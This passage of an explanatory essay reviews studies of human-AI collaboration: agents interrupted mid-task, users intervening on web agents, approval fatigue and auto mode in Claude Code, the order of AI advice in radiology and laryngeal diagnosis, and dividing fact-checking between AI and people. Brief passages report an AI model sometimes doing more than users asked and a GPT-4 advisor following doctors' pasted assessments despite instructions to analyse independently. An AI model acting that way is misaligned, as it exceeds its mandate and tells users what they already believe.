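The workspace also has to attribute each change to the person or the agent. An edit log can do this for objects, but attributing ideas is harder. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built CoTrace, a tool that breaks the goals of a conversation into specific requirements and traces who introduced each one and what prompted it. Across 638 conversations, AI models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping, with a larger share for details than for overall aims. In a sample of requirements that users had introduced under the AI's influence, 60% were prompted by something the AI had produced, such as a draft. When ten users saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved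 by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. If a designer draws a footer because she got the idea from the agent's layout, the edit log will list only her as the contributor, and she may also believe the idea was hers alone.

Rules for conflicting edits are a third requirement. CLEO gives priority to the person's changes, which prevents the reversals that discouraged designers in the first study. But if a designer turns one button blue, the agent still has to decide whether the others should match. Son and colleagues propose that an agent could finish its current operation and pause when the designer's cursor approaches the element it is working on. The designer could also drag the agent's on-screen character towards something she wants it to work on, or away from her own work. Giving her changes priority shouldn't stop the agent from sharing what it knows. If she picks a text colour that some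 readers can't see, the agent should keep her edit and point out the problem.

The last requirement is a plan that the agent can revise. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly on the web than in design.

### Users who change their mind

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents partway through 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a forum. An AI model split each task into an initial request and a later message, and the researchers checked the rewritten tasks by hand. The later message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and the agent couldn't reach the right answer without it. Each agent first carried out the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replayed its actions, inserted the message 60% of the way through by default, and let the agent continue from there.

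In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. It had already entered a starting point when the user named a different one, a museum called Randyland. In a failed run, the agent might acknowledge the change but leave the old address in the "From" box and report times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent replaced the address and recalculated the route before answering. An agent can therefore understand the new request and still fail, because the website is still set up for the old one.

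When a message interrupted their work to add a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reached 23–30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. Interruptions added few actions on average but often made the agents write more. Haiku's output, for example, rose from about 3,900 to 5,600 tokens per task. All six models date from 2025, so today's agents probably do better.

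The interruption rarely caused the agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. When the interruption added a requirement, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers split the missing information over up to three messages, Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell slightly after the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%, which suggests that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

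These gains don't mean that interrupting an agent helps it, because the comparison runs never received the missing information and were almost bound to fail. Measuring how much a user's change of mind hurts an agent's performance would require a comparison with agents that had the full request from the start. The simulated user also never asked for anything impossible to undo, such as sending a message that the agent couldn't take back.

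### When people intervene on the web

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people working with a web agent that they could pause or override for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose.

People stepped in to correct errors, express preferences, and get past obstacles the agent couldn't handle, such as captchas and awkward menus. Some users realised they cared about a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing another. Others took over before the agent had done anything wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't reverse.

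Users also differed in how they intervened. One group almost never did, while another intervened late and finished the task themselves. A third group stepped in often and alternated with the agent. The rest made short, early corrections and then handed control back. No single rule about when to ask for help would suit all of these users. Studies of consultants also find distinct styles of dividing work.

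The researchers therefore trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user was about to intervene. They report accuracy gains of 61–63 percentage points, but the models had performed very poorly before training. The best trained model was right on 85.3% of steps. A rule that always predicted no intervention was equally accurate, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. Unlike the rule, the trained model identified some interventions, but its score for timing them was 0.303 out of 1, barely above Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.293.

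The researchers added the predictions to their agent so that it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen users rated this version 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the ratings measured users' experience rather than the finished work.

### Waits too short to leave

An agent that works for a minute or two also leaves the person with an awkward gap, which Pu and colleagues call a micro-wait. Their interviewees couldn't predict how long a run would last, so they tended either to watch and feel they were wasting time, or to switch to something else and lose track of the task. Someone who switches also has to keep checking back, because the agent may finish or get stuck at any moment.

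Sidecar is a chat panel beside the main agent that reads the agent's conversation and work but can't change either. It lists decisions the agent made without being asked, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss these with Sidecar and prepare her next instruction while the agent runs. She thus gets feedback in real time, but the agent doesn't receive her response until the next hand-off unless she interrupts it.

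Sixteen people did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it, either making short videos or building small web tools. They waited for the agent 119 times, and the median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. People spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. On seven-point scales, the median rating for progress during waits rose from 2 to 5 with Sidecar, and the median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3. Six people spotted unwanted decisions before the agent had finished.

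But mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. People had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to the agent's work, and some felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead. Five also said they used the tool partly because it was new. Son and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), as evidence that editing an agent's plan and supervising its individual steps can correct errors but increase the user's mental burden. The extra effort may be worthwhile if it improves the result, but the ratings can't show whether it did.

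### The case for delegation

A person can avoid that effort by leaving the agent to work. In its case for live exchange, Thinking Machines quoted Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described the model's benefits as less clear in hands-on use. But Anthropic also observes in the card that some hands-on users found the model too slow, and that long autonomous runs brought out its coding ability better. Early testers could describe the task and how to verify progress, then leave the model alone for many hours.

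The passage is compatible with both conclusions, since a faster model might make hands-on work more attractive, while a model that needs less help makes it less necessary. The passage summarizes impressions from staff and outside testers and gives no figures. The same pages describe drawbacks of delegation. The model's mistakes could be subtle and slow to check, it sometimes did more than users had asked, and several engineers found that their ability to verify and steer its work had become the bottleneck. Anthropic still would not let the model fix live systems unsupervised.

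Having a person approve every step is a particularly poor compromise, because the person has to stay involved but contributes very little. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a further problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

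Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of over-reliance. Dangerous commands are a better test. The website Hyrax reports that, of 1,053 such commands, Anthropic's human testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode uses such a classifier instead of asking the user each time. Business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review), although keen users may have been more likely to adopt it.

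Experienced users had already been moving away from step-by-step approval. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Blockchain News puts the figure above 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions, and adds that experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The simpler explanation is that users who have approved everything in advance have to interrupt to stop the agent, whereas those who approve each action can refuse one. Experienced users may instead have been supervising more closely. Many turns leave little time to interrupt. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki, though the very longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

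People can delegate the steps of a task to an AI agent and still set the goals themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to read the transcripts. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had around four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per instruction. Experts delegated more than novices, with 12 actions per instruction compared with five, and their sessions succeeded more than twice as often by the strictest measure. Knowing the subject evidently helps people give instructions that an agent can follow for longer.

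People also seem to examine plans far more carefully than individual steps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its permission requests. Reviewing the plan lets a person focus on the stage where she makes most of her decisions anyway, and she can then leave.

Whether a person should stay and watch an agent work depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how much harm results from catching a mistake late. Suppose a run takes ten minutes and any mistake becomes visible after two. Watching for those two minutes saves eight whenever the agent has to start again. If a minute of watching is as bad for the person as a minute of delay, watching is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of runs go wrong, since 8 × 1/4 = 2. If the agent fails one time in 20, watching takes two minutes and saves an average of 0.4. But if the mistake would delete a customer's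 data and take 100 minutes to repair, watching saves an average of five minutes even at that failure rate, provided the person notices in time.

This calculation assumes that she would recognise a mistake by comparing the work with what she already wanted. Programmers often can, and they can even write an automatic test before the agent starts. A designer who learns what she wants from a half-finished page has more reason to stay while the agent works, because she doesn't yet know what she wants when she reviews the plan, and changing the finished page means redoing work.

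## Diagnosis with the AI's answer shown first or second

An AI that reads medical images has usually finished before the doctor begins, so she can only choose when to see its result, whereas a designer can watch an agent build a page. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes two established arrangements in radiology. With the AI as a concurrent reader, the radiologist can see its results while she interprets the image. With the AI as a second reader, she reads the image first and then turns the results on. In 2023 most commercial programs were validated for one of these uses, but no program was yet licensed to read first and leave the radiologist only to check its results.

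Second reading is a sequential hand-off in which the radiologist reads the image and forms a provisional answer before seeing the AI's marks. Concurrent reading is closer to live feedback, because she sees the marks as she reads. A wrong mark can steer her judgement in concurrent reading, while in second reading a correct mark may arrive after she has made up her mind.

### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

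In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders using 19 radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who had a median of nine years' experience. Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs, in two series of 20 that the software shuffled separately for each person. For every X-ray, they decided which of 33 possible findings were present, making 1,320 decisions each.

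Eleven radiologists used a one-step workflow, which showed the AI's results together with the image. Eight used a two-step workflow and had to record provisional answers before they could see the AI's results and revise their answers. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding, and a red triangle appeared beside the finding's name if the score was 0.6 or higher. To mark the answers, the researchers used earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists per image and counted a finding as present if at least half had reported it. When choosing images, they favoured those on which these earlier readers had disagreed.

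| | AI shown first | AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that the radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in reporting at the 0.6 threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the most reliably labelled findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the most reliably labelled findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
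| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The first row alone doesn't show how much the flags influenced the radiologists, since a radiologist and an AI will often see the same thing. Comparing findings just above and below the threshold is a better test. A finding scored 0.59 is almost as likely to be present as one scored 0.60, but only the second gets a red triangle. If radiologists report the second much more often, the triangle is the likely reason.

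In the one-step group, radiologists reported 20% of findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a line to the scores on each side of the threshold and estimated that crossing it raised the probability of a report by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group.

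Even the smaller jump probably overstates the flag's effect on the two-step group. These radiologists changed so few answers after seeing the AI's results that much of the jump must already have been present in their provisional answers, which may be because findings just above the line differed from those just below it. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate of what showing the flags first added.

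The effect came mostly from findings that don't need immediate care. Radiologists reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow, but for critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake would matter more. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so the pattern needs a separate test.

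### What each order gained and lost

Showing the AI's answer first made radiologists more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable labels, their accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than the two-step group's when the AI was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences are real, showing the answer first raises average accuracy as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than a third of findings, because the loss when it is wrong is twice the gain when it is right. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. But average accuracy gives the same weight to a missed tumour and a false alarm about an old scar, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the order with the lower average.

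Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, above both groups. The AI alone scored 94%, so neither workflow achieved synergy by this measure.

Committing first had the opposite drawback. The two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. Based on the published percentages, they had initially left out an estimated 450 findings that the AI had flagged, and they added 47 of them. They had also reported about 770 findings that the AI hadn't flagged, and they withdrew 18.

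At least 70% of the roughly 410 flags the eight radiologists finally rejected were false alarms, since they missed 17% of the findings that were present, or about 124 in total. But at most about 130 of the roughly 750 unflagged findings they kept can have been correct, since the AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings that were present, or about 130 across the eight radiologists. The good advice they ignored was therefore mainly the absence of a flag. The one-step group ignored the absence of a flag almost as often, so the order of the workflow can explain only a small part of this.

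Several things may discourage people from revising their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues point to the effort of reopening a reading the radiologist has just finished, and the two-step group often spent little time on the AI's results. The radiologist's own answer can also anchor their judgment. *The Devil's Advocate*, which discusses an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, suggests that late advice makes a contradiction more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity.

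The two-step workflow didn't take longer, which surprised the researchers. The groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. Yet the two-step group rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding the AI hadn't flagged (6% compared with 11%). The one-step group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt, which is sensible even when it doesn't change the final answer.

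Radiologists agreed with each other more in the one-step group, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such consistency is usually good, but in programmes where two radiologists read every scan, it may mean their judgements are less independent.

These comparisons rest on 11 people in one group and 8 in the other. The researchers had estimated only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They accepted a looser standard of significance than usual, and the difference between 71% and 65% met only that standard. The figures of 62% and 66% have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so that gap could easily be chance. The jump at the threshold is much firmer evidence. The radiologists had only a single image and no case history, and they knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

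### When people do revise

In other settings, people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's change it far more often. In the German breast-screening programme, radiologists accepted more than a quarter of the software's alerts. Each of those alerts marked a suspect region, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only a triangle beside the name of a finding and had to search the image for what had triggered it. One participant complained of spending time searching for something that wasn't there.

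In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases, either from the outset or after writing down their own assessment. The doctors scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did score 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took an average of 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the AI-second group.

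The doctors who gave their own assessment first still benefited from the advice. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system wrote a comparison of the two assessments that commented on their disagreements, and the doctors then had to keep or revise each answer. This probably made the advice harder to ignore than a triangle on a finished form.

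The AI in this trial may have been anchored too. Doctors in the second group pasted their assessments into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its answers showed signs of following the doctors' assessments. Such a second opinion can repeat a doctor's mistake and make the doctor more confident in it. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's assessment.

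### Reading time and accuracy on CT scans

Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies from 2010 to 2022 in which radiologists looked at CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early signs of cancer. When radiologists read the scan unaided and then saw the AI's output (second reading), they took an average of 78 seconds longer per case than with unaided reading alone. When they had the AI's output from the start (concurrent reading), they took 11 seconds less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

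The extra time for second reading is plausible, because the radiologist checks the AI's marks after completing a full reading. In one of the studies, there could be up to 50 marks to check per patient. But the estimate comes from three studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. The concurrent estimate comes from two studies, and its interval, from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes added, is too wide to show whether concurrent reading saves or adds time. Gleeson and colleagues had already reported that several studies found concurrent reading faster than second reading, with minimally poorer performance.

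AI assistance helped radiologists find more nodules. In the three studies that Singh and colleagues could combine, sensitivity, the share of real nodules that radiologists found, rose by about 14 percentage points. Radiologists found 39% more nodules with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 8% to 79%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated readings by the same radiologists as independent.

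That combined result doesn't show which order is better, since all three studies appear among the review's second-reader results. Across the individual studies, sensitivity rose in both arrangements:

| | Studies | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 5 | 21–74% | 38–86% |
| Concurrent reader | 3 | 64–72% | 80–84% |

The narrower range for concurrent reading reflects more recent software and more similar studies. The review also describes one of the three concurrent studies as second reading elsewhere, which makes the comparison even less reliable. Only one study, by Hsu and colleagues, reported sensitivity for both orders with the same six radiologists. The radiologists found 64% of nodules unaided, 82% with the AI as second reader and 80% with the AI as concurrent reader. Any effect of the order on finding nodules is small compared with the effect of using the AI at all.

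Radiologists detected more nodules with the AI, but in four of the five studies that counted false alarms, they also marked between 0.05 and 1.86 more false nodules per scan. The review couldn't break these counts down by reading order. According to the review, second reading gives radiologists practice in finding nodules for themselves, while regular concurrent reading might weaken their skills.

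Some second-reader designs make an increase in sensitivity almost inevitable. In one study in the review, the AI's list left out every nodule the radiologist had already found, so she could add nodules but had little reason to withdraw any. Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues (2022) went further in *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays*, assuming that radiologists would accept every nodule the AI caught. Under this assumption, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 66% to 80%, while their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 76% to 66%. The average number of X-rays with missed nodules fell by 22. If radiologists reconsidered only 5% of their disagreements with the AI, as in the veterinary experiment, they would catch about one of those 22.

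### Counting changes of answer

A study that records people's answers before they see advice can measure how they respond to it instead of assuming it. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to judge the cause of hoarseness from voice recordings and patient information, choosing among seven categories that included a healthy voice. One to two weeks later, the clinicians judged the same cases again, this time with their first answers and a card showing an AI model's suggestion and reasons. The researchers scored both answers against the diagnosis doctors had reached after examining the larynx.

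Across 800 paired assessments, clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. The model was right in 536 assessments, and in 94 of these (17.5%) the clinician changed a wrong answer to the right one. The model was wrong in the other 264, and in 28 of these (10.6%) the clinician changed the right answer to a wrong one.

Those rates understate how strongly clinicians responded, because they include cases where the clinician's first answer was already right when the model was right, or already wrong when the model was wrong. When the model was right, 240 first answers were wrong, and clinicians corrected 94 of them (39%). When the model was wrong, 102 first answers were right, and clinicians changed 28 of them (27%) to wrong answers. In four of those 28, the clinician chose a wrong answer that the model hadn't suggested, which leaves 24 clear cases of following bad advice.

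The study's figures allow a full breakdown:

| Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Assessments | Clinician switched to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 296 | Already the same |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 94 (39%) |
| Right | Wrong | 102 | 24 (24%) |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different | 87 | 33 (38%) |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 75 | Already the same |

Clinicians and the model disagreed at first in 429 assessments, and clinicians adopted the model's answer in 151 of them, a reliance rate of 35%. The 151 include 33 switches from one wrong answer to another, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. The rate excludes the 75 shared mistakes because the clinicians made them before they saw the card.

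Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. In 146 assessments, the clinician started with a wrong answer, saw the right one on the card and still ended up wrong. Always following the model would have produced 67% accuracy, about 10 points more than the clinicians achieved. Always keeping the right answer when either the clinician or the model had it would have produced 80%, because at least one of them was right in 638 assessments. Together they could therefore have outperformed either alone, but the clinicians couldn't identify the better answer reliably enough. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, and after correction for multiple tests that difference could be due to chance.

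The 24 switches to a wrong answer may not have been unreasonable. When the model and the clinician disagreed, the model was right 56% of the time and the clinician 24%. Someone who knew only those odds should have switched every time, which would have led to more switches to a wrong answer but more correct answers overall. By the standard of an ideally rational decision-maker, the clinicians as a group relied on the model too little. But they didn't know the odds, and in any particular case a clinician may have had good reason to trust her own ear.

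Trainees switched to the model's answer in 67% of disagreements and chief physicians in 9%, although the evidence for this gap was weaker once the analysis allowed for variation between individuals. Trainees gained 13 points in accuracy and chief physicians gained 3. On other tasks, switching readily can introduce errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI raised inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance.

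Counting changes also treats every mistake as equally serious. In the laryngeal study, clinicians recognised 54% of cancerous and precancerous cases before they saw the card and 75% afterwards, while their specificity for these cases fell from 91% to 88%. A patient would probably accept that trade-off even if the total number of correct answers had stayed the same.

### What a change of answer can't show

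The laryngeal study had no group that saw the cases again without the card, so some clinicians may have changed their minds because they had a second look. Hou and colleagues offer a partial check. When the clinician and the model were both right at first, the clinician changed to a wrong answer in 15 of 296 assessments, or 5%. At that rate, about 5 of the 28 losses would have happened without bad advice. The true number could be higher, because clinicians are less likely to change an answer that the card confirms.

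In concurrent reading, clinicians see the AI's answer from the start and record no provisional answer, so researchers can't count how many answers changed and have to compare groups, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Asking for a provisional answer can itself reduce reliance on the AI, so a hospital can't infer from the laryngeal study's 35% how often clinicians would follow the same model in concurrent reading.

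When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial movement towards the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts worked alone at first and repeated the task with AI estimates after a gap of two weeks. A standard measure for such data is the weight of advice:

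$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ is the AI's and $F$ is the final one. A weight of 0 means that the person kept her initial estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's. A radiologist who would have said 40% alone but settles on 65% after seeing the AI's 70% gives it a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the AI's. It falls below 0 if people move away from the AI's estimate and rises above 1 if they move past it.

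In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but a sensible person would also give a weight near 0.5 to an independent adviser as good as herself. Anchoring, in the sense of unwarranted influence, is easier to identify when the AI is wrong. The researchers found that experts replaced correct estimates with inaccurate ones at a rate of about 7%, and that these errors were larger under time pressure.

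The gap between sessions can also make it look as if the AI influenced the expert when it didn't. Suppose an expert would usually estimate 50% for an image but carelessly says 40% the first time, and the AI says 60%. Two weeks later she returns to her usual 50% without considering the AI's answer. The formula gives a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. If the AI's estimates are good, these errors don't cancel out, because second attempts tend to correct unusually bad first ones, which on average moves them towards the AI's estimates. Having a group repeat the task without AI would show how much of the movement occurs without the AI's influence.

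All of these measures also depend on knowing the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

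The AI was trained on labels from the same database, so it could reproduce their mistakes. The scoring then rewarded students who copied such a mistake and penalized those who correctly rejected it. The new panel was also an imperfect standard, because its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. The researchers' treatment of uncertain images determined whether students appeared to over-rely more on the AI's positive or negative answers. Diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or direct examination avoid much of this problem, so the laryngeal figures are easier to trust than those for the dogs' X-rays.

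## Fact-checking with claims divided between AI and people

Selective automation leaves people only the cases the AI is unsure about, whereas changing when a radiologist sees the AI's answer still leaves her reading every image. Suppose a newsroom has to mark 100 claims as true or false. The AI is confident about 60 and gets 57 (95%) of them right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right, so it scores 81 on its own. If people get 28 (70%) of those 40 right, dividing the claims gives 57 + 28 = 85. If people would get 48 (80%) of the other 60 right, they would score 48 + 28 = 76 on their own. The division therefore achieves synergy, because it scores higher than either the AI or people alone, even though no claim gets two judgements.

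A confidence threshold is the simplest way to divide cases, but it ignores who receives the rest. The AI might be 60% sure of one claim about local football and of another about chemistry, while people are right about 80% of such football claims and 55% of such chemistry claims. Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, helped to establish, also takes people's abilities into account. As *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) explains, the system combines a classifier $h$, which answers, with a rejector $r$, which chooses who answers. If $r = 0$ the classifier decides, and if $r = 1$ the person does. Counting each mistake as 1, training aims to minimise the average of

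$$(1-r)\,\mathbf{1}[h \neq y] + r\,\mathbf{1}[m \neq y]$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $m$ is the person's. A well-trained rejector would send the football claim to a person and keep the chemistry claim. But the formula treats people's answers as fixed, and people may answer differently once they can see the AI's prediction.

### What the fact-checkers did

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how to divide claims between AI and people when people respond to the AI. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States judged 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of about 42,000 that annotators had written from Wikipedia passages and tables, and 65.4% were true. Each screen showed a statement, a link to a Google search and the probability that the statement was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access.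 Participants used a slider to give their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probabilities. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct.

Participants got 73.5% of statements right, and always following the AI would have scored 73.3%. They did well on different statements, though, as the researchers' estimates at three probabilities show:

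| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see that probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction did worse than if they had copied it, but they did better when it was unsure.

### Ranking policies with one curve

The last column gives three points on a curve that Agarwal and colleagues call $V(x)$, the probability that a person answers correctly when the AI's stated probability is $x$. The AI alone is right with probability $x$ if it answers "true" and $1-x$ if it answers "false". The best available accuracy at each $x$ is therefore

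$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}$$

The estimated curve was above the AI's accuracy only when $x$ was between 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy was to let people decide in that range and the AI decide elsewhere. The expected accuracy of this policy, calculated by averaging $W(x)$ over all the statements, was 75.1%.

The shape of the curve also indicates whether to show people the prediction. Suppose half the statements have an AI probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see these figures are right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If they see only the overall average of 52.5%, the curve implies they are right about 63% of the time, so hiding the prediction makes them less accurate. This holds whenever the curve is convex, meaning it lies below a straight line between any two of its points, and the data were consistent with that. Between 33% and 69%, however, the curve is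 nearly flat, so people gain very little from seeing the exact figure.

The method doesn't need a model of human psychology, because if people distrust the AI or stop looking things up, the effect is already included in how often they are right. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. For example, people who see "70%" should be as accurate as people who learn that the AI's figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Under this assumption, the researchers could predict the results of policies they hadn't yet tried.

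In September 2024 they tested five policies in 80,000 new judgements. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Expected from the first stage | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
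| People decide everything and see one of three rounded predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

No forecast was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without predictions, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people. Forecasting people's assisted accuracy from their unaided accuracy would have worked much worse. For statements with a rounded prediction of 24%, this method would have forecast 61% accuracy, but people who saw the 24% prediction scored 73%.

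Dividing the statements between the AI and people scored 2.6 points higher than having people decide every statement with the AI's prediction in view, and 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Showing people the prediction on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided all of them with the prediction in view. Dividing the statements cut that average to 20 seconds with the prediction and 16 without it, counting the statements nobody had to read.

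These gains are modest, and the task is hard for amateurs. Answering "true" every time would have scored about 65%, and verdicts that are wrong a quarter of the time are too unreliable for a newsroom to publish. The experiment is better evidence about how to divide fact-checking between AI and people than about whether this team was accurate enough.

### Why people did worse than the AI's confident answers

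People could have fallen short because they trusted the AI too little or because they trusted themselves too much. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues needed a model of how people combine evidence, with stronger assumptions than the $V(x)$ method. In a simple version, a person's final probability $p$ depends on the AI's probability $x$ and on the probability $s$ that her own evidence supports:

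$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{c}$$

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, and true and false claims are equally common, the correct weights $b$ and $c$ are both 1. Participants' estimated weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves.

Suppose the AI gives a claim 3 to 1 odds of being true (75%), while a participant's own search suggests 1 to 2 (33%). Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 2, or 60%, so she should answer "true". With the estimated weights, she gets 44% and answers "false". Correcting only the weight on her own evidence raises this to 55% and changes her answer to "true". Correcting only the weight on the AI leaves her just short of 50%.

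The same pattern appeared in the full analysis, where removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, and removing neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This is partly sensible, because a search is less likely to change the answer. The reduced effort did little harm overall, though the researchers estimate that people's own evidence became 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated below 25%. Overconfidence was worst among people who hadn't consulted outside sources.

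### What a better AI leaves for people

The August 2026 revision of the paper applies the same curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people decided the 13.9% of statements in the uncertain range, the predicted accuracy would be 86.7%. If people decided every statement with Sol's predictions in view, it would be 83.0%, more than three points lower than Sol alone.

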